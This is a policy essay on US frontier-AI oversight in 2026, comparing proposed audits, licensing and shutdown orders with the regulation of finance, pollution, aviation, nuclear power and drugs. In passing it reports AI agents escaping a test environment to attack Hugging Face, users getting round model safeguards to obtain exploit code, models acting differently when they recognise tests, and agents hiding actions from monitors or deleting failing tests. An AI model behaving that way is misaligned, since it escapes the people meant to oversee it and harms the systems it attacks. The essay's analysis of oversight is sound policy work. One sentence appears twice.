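The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill has no end date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, thinks even three years is too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that differing state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses.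 That is a reasonable worry about AI law in general, but it is a weak argument against audits that apply only to companies with a billion dollars of AI spending.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would add audits of recursive self-improvement and preempt only weaker state laws. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

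She may not need him, because bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse, and Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress. Ted Lieu, who will then be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing, which would also set a federal minimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The sponsors also dropped the whistleblower protections in their June draft, an omission that *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises. This also matters for audits, because auditors depend on interviews and an engineer who fears for her job may not volunteer information they don't ask for.

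### The state bills

Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315 in spring 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, whereas California's SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Illinois audits might never begin. Under Trahan's revision, the Illinois audit requirements would still apply to the extent that they are stricter than the federal ones.

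An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified developer would have had a defence if someone sued it over harm the model caused. The bill draws on an idea that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark call "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the goals, licenses private regulators and lets them compete on methods.

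Competition among certifiers might improve their tests, but it might also make them easier, because a developer that wants protection from lawsuits has a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. The government can withdraw a certifier's licence, though perhaps only after something has gone wrong. Victims might also lose a lawsuit because of a certificate they had never heard of. Amodei, whose company would presumably qualify for such protection, has argued against it.

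AB 1405, a bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. Without enrolment, the state could not easily keep bad auditors out, though enrolment alone doesn't show that an auditor is good.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

Under the House bill, the developer would choose and pay both its auditor and its IVO. Companies have chosen and paid their financial auditors in the same way for a century, and the best-known failure of that arrangement is Arthur Andersen. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other services. When Carl Bass, a partner who advised on accounting standards, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and in 2001 Andersen took him off the account. Enron collapsed that December. Andersen staff had shredded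 Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already lost its clients.

Andersen's fee did not depend on a favourable opinion, so the House bill's ban on such fees would not have stopped this. Andersen wanted Enron to hire it again. An IVO could feel more pressure to keep its clients than Andersen did, because only a handful of companies in the country would be large enough to need one. The bill requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, which is hard if nearly all its income comes from three or four AI developers.

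Congress kept the client-pays system after Enron but added several safeguards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It moved the hiring decision from managers to independent directors, and it made the lead partner on each audit step down after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors' work and can fine or bar them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory levy, so it does not depend on any one firm's goodwill.

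Inspection seems to improve audits. Some countries long refused to let the board inspect their accounting firms, which gave researchers a comparison group. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors the board could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might fail, and more likely to report weak controls, than those it couldn't. Still, in 46% of the audits the board inspected in 2023, the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. That figure overstates the general problem, since inspectors look for risky audits, and a poor audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The board's inspection plans have also leaked. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after its staff used stolen lists of the audits due for inspection.

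### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where many plants have to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. The plants used to choose and pay the auditor themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

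Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new auditing system for two years. Under this system, they assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Engineers went back to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

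Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by a modest average of about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

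The changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But the auditors' skills were probably not the main problem, because the same pool of auditors became much more honest once the plants stopped choosing and paying them.

Congress could copy most of this. Developers would pay into a fund, the under secretary would assign the IVOs, and another team would repeat a random sample of the tests. The bill already lets the under secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but an official has to decide to order one. Congress would have to widen the under secretary's power to charge fees.

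This approach doesn't fit AI perfectly. With only a few qualified IVOs, random assignment may send a specialist in biological weapons to a company whose main danger is cyberattacks. Two competent teams can also honestly disagree about a model, which they would seldom do about a chimney's emissions. But many of the facts in an assessment can be checked as easily as a smoke reading, such as how long a test ran, which version of the model the testers used and whether anyone got past the safeguards.

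### Boeing's inspectors and the embedded evaluators

Regulators sometimes let a company's own employees check its product because those employees know it best. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration long delegated much of the certification of new aircraft to Boeing staff, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's signal. It later made the software much more powerful, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. The software played a central part in both crashes. A House committee's investigation (2020) cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf said they perceived potential undue pressure. Congress tightened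 the system in 2020, partly by giving the FAA a say in who does this work and banning interference with them.

The agency had good reason to delegate, since it could never have hired enough engineers to check every part. But it had lost track of which decisions mattered most, and Boeing had a commercial reason not to point them out. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's own safety team would be in the same position, probably with fewer experts of its own.

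In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. This would reverse Boeing's arrangement, because the evaluators would be outsiders working inside the company. An evaluator who can read internal messages and agent logs every week could do part of each of the three auditing jobs, and might notice an escaped agent long before an annual audit would reveal it.

OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other evaluators are the main step since then. They bring in people who know how to test models, and ordinary audit firms have few such people. But no law requires OpenAI to renew the agreements or defines what the evaluators may examine or publish, and OpenAI has already narrowed an outside review of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic set a better precedent in 2025, when it let METR review its assessment of whether its models might sabotage its work. METR accepted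 the overall conclusion but published its disagreements with some of the reasoning.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, also embeds evaluators. It keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, pays them itself and reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't come to think like the plant's staff, which can happen quickly. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept examiners inside large banks, found that some had become too deferential to the bankers they supervised. Public pay and fixed terms would address much of Gabriela Ramos's concern about who chooses the evaluators, though a public agency would struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

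### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not learned the lesson from it. Little radiation escaped, but a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined.

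About every two years, the institute sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and where people cut corners. They watch the operators at work, read the maintenance records and give the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. The institute keeps its reports confidential, so staff have less reason to hide problems. But it discusses the grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership in the institute and charges more to insure plants with poor grades.

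Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. This gave each company a strong reason to care how the others ran their plants. They could also be open with one another, since most were local monopolies and did not compete for customers.

The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but peer pressure alone did not get its owner to change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's opinion then had much more influence. It pressed the owner's board with a damning report on the company's management, and the chief executive soon retired.

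American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and around 90% from the early 2000s, which suggests that companies were running them much better. Stricter regulation and changes in electricity markets also contributed. Inspectors still missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

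| Mechanism | Who answers | For what | To whom | On what evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill's annual audit | Large developers | Following their own framework | Commerce Department and attorneys general | Records, systems and interviews | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
| House bill's licensed IVO | Very large developers | Keeping catastrophic risk below a model's benefits | Commerce Department and attorneys general | Unredacted records, systems and interviews | Publicity; fines for obstruction; possible emergency order |
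| Embedded evaluators | Companies that admit them | Whatever the agreement covers | The evaluators | Access much like an employee's | Bad publicity, if the evaluators may publish |
| Nuclear peer inspection | Plant operators | Meeting the industry's standards | Other operators | Visits by experienced peers | Poor grade and higher premiums; regulator can close the plant |

AI companies meet some of the conditions that made peer inspection work. Each is somewhat exposed to the others' accidents. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced a bill to let the government shut down other companies' systems as well as OpenAI's. The companies are also few enough for their chief executives to meet as a group. They already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which shares safety information but doesn't inspect its members.

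AI companies compete fiercely, and a rival's engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth billions of dollars. Inspectors would therefore have to come from research groups, government, or companies that don't build frontier models. AI companies also have no shared insurer that could charge careless members higher premiums.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. It could set the common standard that adequacy reviews need, but a standard does little unless someone checks whether companies meet it and can punish those that don't. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does both for American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public have to join, and the authority examines them and can expel them. A federal regulator approves its rules. If membership in an AI body were voluntary, a company could leave as soon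 as it disagreed with the body, and no American regulator has the power over a frontier developer that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had over Peach Bottom.

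## Licences and reviews before training or release

An auditor may discover that a model is dangerous after millions of people have started using it. Under a licensing system, the developer has to persuade an authority before training or releasing a model, and wait if the authority doesn't answer.

Requiring a licence also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must collect the evidence and loses money every week until the official is convinced. Without that requirement, an official who wants to stop a model must find out about it, collect evidence and justify her order while the company carries on.

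Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of its safety was weak, so she kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days. She was still asking when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. A busier reviewer could have let the drug go on sale by not replying. Congress reversed the rule in 1962, and since then companies have needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

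The FDA still uses the older default for early trials, so a company can start testing a drug on people 30 days after it files its plans unless the agency objects. The FDA allows this because a trial exposes few people and doctors watch them closely. An AI law could likewise let some steps go ahead unless the regulator objects and require approval before others.

### Licensing the company, the training run, internal use and the release

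A company licence depends on the developer having competent managers, good security and a working system for reporting problems. Registration is much weaker because it only establishes who the developers are. New York requires large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Australia's government wants something closer to a licence. After the Medicare breach, it announced that any frontier company would have to maintain security controls and allow independent evaluation to operate in the country. The plan has no thresholds or start date yet, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

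A training licence is hard to judge because the model doesn't exist yet. The authority could look at how the company's earlier models behaved, how it would protect the new model's weights from theft, how it would monitor agents during training, and what findings would make it stop training early. Before staff use the model on the company's own systems, testers can examine the model itself. Before release, they can also try to defeat its final safeguards. If the company plans to publish the weights, the release review is the authority's last chance to refuse, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

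A release licence would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack. A training licence might have prevented it, but only if an inspector had checked whether agents could get out of the test environment.

### How a reactor gets its licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor licensing in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also promoted nuclear power. A company can ask for a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or apply for both at once. Southern Nuclear applied for both together for two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia.

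It applied in March 2008. Its safety analysis described the site, the design, possible accidents and the equipment that would contain them. The commission's staff sent questions and wrote their own evaluation, and a separate committee of scientists and engineers reviewed the case. The commissioners held a public hearing and approved the licence by four to one in February 2012.

After that approval, Southern Nuclear still had to build each reactor and pass hundreds of inspections and tests listed in the licence before it could start it up. The commission didn't allow the company to load fuel into the first one until August 2022. The two reactors cost over $30 billion, mostly because of construction problems, but applying for approval can be expensive too. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing a 12,000-page application for approval of its design.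 In 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

The law requires "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public, which is well short of certainty. To support that assurance, engineers combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies to estimate how often the core would be seriously damaged. The commission's benchmark is less than once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor.

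A reactor licence lasts 40 years, and the owner can apply to extend it. The people who operate the controls need their own licences. The owner can make minor changes without approval, but must apply again for changes beyond what the original safety analysis covered. An AI licence would need a similar rule, because developers update their models constantly and reviewing every update would overwhelm any agency.

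### How a drug gets approved

A drug maker first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then gives the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to look for harmful effects, and then to a few hundred patients. The final trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred or several thousand patients. The human trials usually take six or seven years altogether, and about nine in ten drugs that enter them never reach the market.

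The company then sends the FDA its data and a fee of more than $4 million. The agency's staff often reanalyse the data, inspect the factory and sometimes consult outside experts. They aim to decide within about a year, or eight months for urgent drugs. The law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works, and the agency must also judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. Estimates of the average cost of developing a new drug, including spending on drugs that fail, range from roughly $1 billion to $2.6 billion.

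Even the drug approval process misses many safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that 32% later had a significant safety problem, usually one that led to a new warning. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then.

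Drug companies stay under supervision after approval. They must report serious unexpected side effects within 15 days, and since 2007 the FDA has been able to order further studies. A frontier model is more like a drug than a reactor in that its makers learn what it does mostly by trying it out. Supervision after approval is therefore at least as important for AI as for drugs.

### From Altman's testimony to the June order

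In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued that rules that operate only after harm will often come too late, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, with licences as one way to enforce the standards. It also warned that licences could slow innovation and protect established companies.

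By 2025 Altman had changed his mind, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". That year Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar developers from releasing their most powerful models unless they took part in tests run by the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress did not pass the bill.

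In 2026 the White House turned to reviews before release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order states that the review provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing. Because only hacking ability counts, a model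 that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had reportedly cleared a wider release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review had become voluntary in name only.

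The center is a left-leaning think tank unsympathetic to this president, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also describes a "de facto" licensing scheme in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

In practice the government can refuse a release, but it has published no standard for companies to meet and has no deadline for answering them, and companies have no clear way to appeal. Adam Conner, who wrote the center's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had not published its review framework by 13 October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers. He also worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured rival release its own. A licensing law that required written reasons, which a court could examine,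 would make such favouritism harder.

### Bans, charters and standards before Congress

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic proposal. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

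The ban defines superintelligence very broadly. According to the summary, it covers any system that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that today's models already qualify. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria in the bill, including the capacity to get into secured systems without authorisation. If that criterion alone were enough, the ban would cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A vague definition is less of a problem for a licensing system than for a permanent ban, because an official can approve a harmless model that the definition happens to cover.

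A bank-style federal charter would license an AI company as a whole. Before the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency lets a national bank open, it examines the business plan, the capital and the proposed managers. Examiners keep checking the bank afterwards, and the office can impose conditions or ultimately close it. An AI charter could cover security, staffing and internal reporting in the same way. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and a regulator may hesitate to revoke the charter of a company that thousands of businesses rely on. A charter would therefore work best alongside reviews of individual models.

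ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes bank-style supervision of AI developers, but without requiring a licence like a bank's charter. A permanent federal team, modelled on the one the Federal Reserve uses for the largest banks, would inspect each developer's safety practices while other officials tested its models. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, work would stop until they settled the dispute, which gives the plan part of the force of a licence.

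Senator Maria Cantwell published her framework on 7 October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would verify that developers meet the federal safeguards before release. Democrats have won the Senate, so Cantwell could chair its Commerce Committee from January.

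It is unclear whether her framework amounts to a licence. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* supports the choice of NIST because its standards are usually voluntary. But an audit before release would achieve little if the company could fail it and release the model anyway, so legislators would have to say who can refuse permission to release it.

Senate negotiators discussed a weaker arrangement in September. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A developer that heard nothing from the government could presumably go ahead. The negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release.

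| Mechanism | Who answers | For what | To whom | On what evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licence | Plant owner | Adequate protection of the public | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safety analysis, inspections and tests | No construction or fuel without approval |
| Drug approval | Drug maker | A drug that works, with benefits above its risks | FDA | Controlled trials | No sale without approval |
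| June 2026 order | Developers that volunteer | Hacking ability of new models | National Security Agency and other agencies | Classified tests, early access | None in the order; export controls in practice |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Developers | Staying below superintelligence; following the new agency's rules | New cabinet-level agency | Monitoring throughout a model's life | No deployment; closure or prison for violations |
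| Cantwell's framework | Developers | Meeting federal standards | Federal government | Continuous tests, audits before release | Unclear |

According to Tam's *United States*, none of the federal proposals for mandatory evaluation before release had become law by late November. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new AI rules. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress, short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto on their own.

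### A safety case as the application

A licensing authority has to ask for more than test results, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators began to require safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator, which knows the platform best, has to find the dangers and explain why its precautions are enough, and the regulator checks the argument for flaws.

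A safety case for releasing the model in the hospital example might contain:

- **The proposed use.** The exact version, who could use it, and which tools it could operate.
- **The dangers.** These would include criminals using it against hospitals, and the model itself breaking into other systems.
- **The claim.** For example, that the model would not give a criminal group much more help than tools it already has.
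- **The argument.** The model lacks the ability, its safeguards block the misuse, or monitoring would catch the misuse in time.
- **The evidence.** All relevant tests, including those that went badly, and the objections of staff and outside evaluators.
- **The limits.** What nobody has tested, and which discoveries would oblige the company to withdraw the model.

The engineers found that a persistent user could obtain attack code, which would contradict the claim about safeguards. The company would have to fix the problem or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. An official would then decide whether to accept that risk, instead of the manager who called it "within tolerance".

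OpenAI's November proposal would in effect require safety cases, but it leaves open who would read them and what would happen to a developer whose case was poor.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. The authority therefore needs reviewers whose job is to challenge the safety case, and who have access to the model to run their own tests.

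### What tests cannot yet show

Test results are much stronger evidence that a model can do something dangerous than that it cannot. Testers may not have found the right instructions, and a user may later connect the model to better tools.

Testers need a very large number of runs to rule out rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, independently each time. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* test runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean runs allow testers to say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000. But a rate just below that would still produce almost a million failures in a billion runs, and OpenAI's security review in the summer covered billions. Testers would need about three billion clean runs to support a claim of fewer than one failure in a billion.

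Even that calculation assumes that tests resemble real use. A pill works the same way in a trial as outside it, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AI engineers also can't add up the known failure rates of the parts, as reactor engineers do, because they don't know which parts of a model produce a given behaviour.

So an AI authority could not honestly require models to meet a numerical standard like the one for reactors. It could still license a model in stages, as in a drug trial, starting with a small group of users under close monitoring and allowing wider use only if the results were good. It could also refuse a licence when the evidence is plainly bad, as it was in the hospital example.

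### The objections to licensing

Compute thresholds in law can quickly become outdated. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about an eighth as many in two years, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill makes this worse because the energy secretary could change the 10^26 definition only with Congress's approval. ARI also starts from 10^26 operations, combined with $100 million in yearly training costs, but would have the regulator review the number on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by capability. This is better, provided the regulator publishes the capability tests in enough detail for companies to know when they need to apply.

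Licences can also protect large firms from competition. A company with thousands of employees can afford a department that writes applications, and NuScale's costs show how expensive applying can be. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress on extreme AI risks said that new requirements should not bar new entrants. A high spending threshold would exempt most start-ups, and the authority could reduce fees for the rest, as the FDA does by waiving the application fee for a small company's first drug. A challenger just reaching the frontier would still face a real cost, but that seems worth accepting because a new company's model can be just as dangerous as an established one's.

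t seems worth accepting, because a new company's model can be just as dangerous as an established one's.

Governments have few people who could review a frontier model. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reports that Cantwell wants federal agencies to lead the testing with help from the national laboratories. ARI thinks the government can build the expertise but may eventually struggle with the number of reviews, so it would let accredited private verifiers do some of the compliance work. Only officials would ever judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. Initially only a handful of companies would need a licence, and their fees could pay for competitive salaries. If the agency still had too few reviewers, it would either approve models it had not understood or delay good ones.

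Delaying a release can harm people. Patients can die waiting for a useful drug, and a hospital could lose weeks in which a new model might have found the flaws in its software. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after Congress tightened drug law in 1962, although other economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused. A ten-month review of an AI model could easily last longer than the model stays at the frontier.

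But reviews don't have to be that slow. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has agreed to target dates for its decisions. Typical review times have fallen from around two years to about one. In 2020 the FDA took three weeks to authorise Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use, partly because it had been following the trials closely. Officials could likewise examine an AI model while the company is still training it. They could also let hospitals and other defenders use it early, as the June order does with trusted partners.

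The hardest models to license are those a company already uses internally. If only release requires a licence, a developer can keep its strongest model private and use it to build the next one, the danger that worries Amodei most. ARI would count internal use as deployment, so that the same standards apply whether or not the public ever sees the model. Models in use when the law takes effect could get temporary licences with a deadline for a full application. The FDA faced a much larger backlog after 1962, when it had to review more than 3,000 products it had allowed on the market without proof that they worked. It found around 1,000 ineffective, but the review took over two decades.

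A licence for internal use would be hard to enforce, since a company can run a model on its own computers without outsiders noticing. Inspectors would need records of the largest training runs and of which models staff and agents are using, and a way to check those records against the company's use of computing power.

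## Orders to suspend or shut down a model

A licence limits what a developer may start doing, but officials also need a way to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous while running. A law that creates this power has to specify what event allows an order, which official issues it and on what evidence. It also has to specify how the developer carries out the order, how long it lasts and which court can overturn it. The U.S. government had to improvise most of these details in June 2026, when it first forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model.

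### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5, for the public, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a few partners who defend computer systems. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that on the afternoon of 12 June the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

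The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but it named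 the models, so others can check. If Anthropic is right, the order did not remove the danger, because other models could do the same thing.

Commerce relied on export-control law, which lets it tell a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technology. But the order covered all foreigners and identified no military use.

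It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything, because users receive the model's answers but never the model itself. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible, at least for answers that would help someone build a cyber weapon. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

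The government lifted the controls a week later, on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce's AI testing centre reviewed the safeguards first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that are more capable than existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

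According to GovCon Wire, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Without a published standard, other developers cannot tell from the case what would get their own models suspended or restored.

### When the House bills would allow an order

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must meet the bill's usual threshold of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". A risk can be present for years without any harm being near, so a Secretary could read the condition loosely.

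The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. Other kinds require no harm, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the definition could include a programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the software.

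Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside "structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, since the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. Homeland Security could also extend the bill to unreleased models, because it may update the definitions of covered companies and technology by rule. It can't change the definition of an incident this way, so Congress would have to remove the testing exclusion.

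The revenue condition creates another gap. The law covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, the law would not cover a new one during its first months, when outsiders know least about it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no revenue condition and covers training and internal use, so it could have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but somebody would have had to notice them and tell the Secretary in time.

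### Who decides, for how long, and with what review

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security about an order to suspend or shut down a model, but does not need the under secretary's agreement. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. For a final order, the Secretary must put the facts and reasons in writing. The Secretary must include a technical assessment only if he or she has published methods that apply, so a Secretary who wants to avoid these assessments has a reason not to publish methods.

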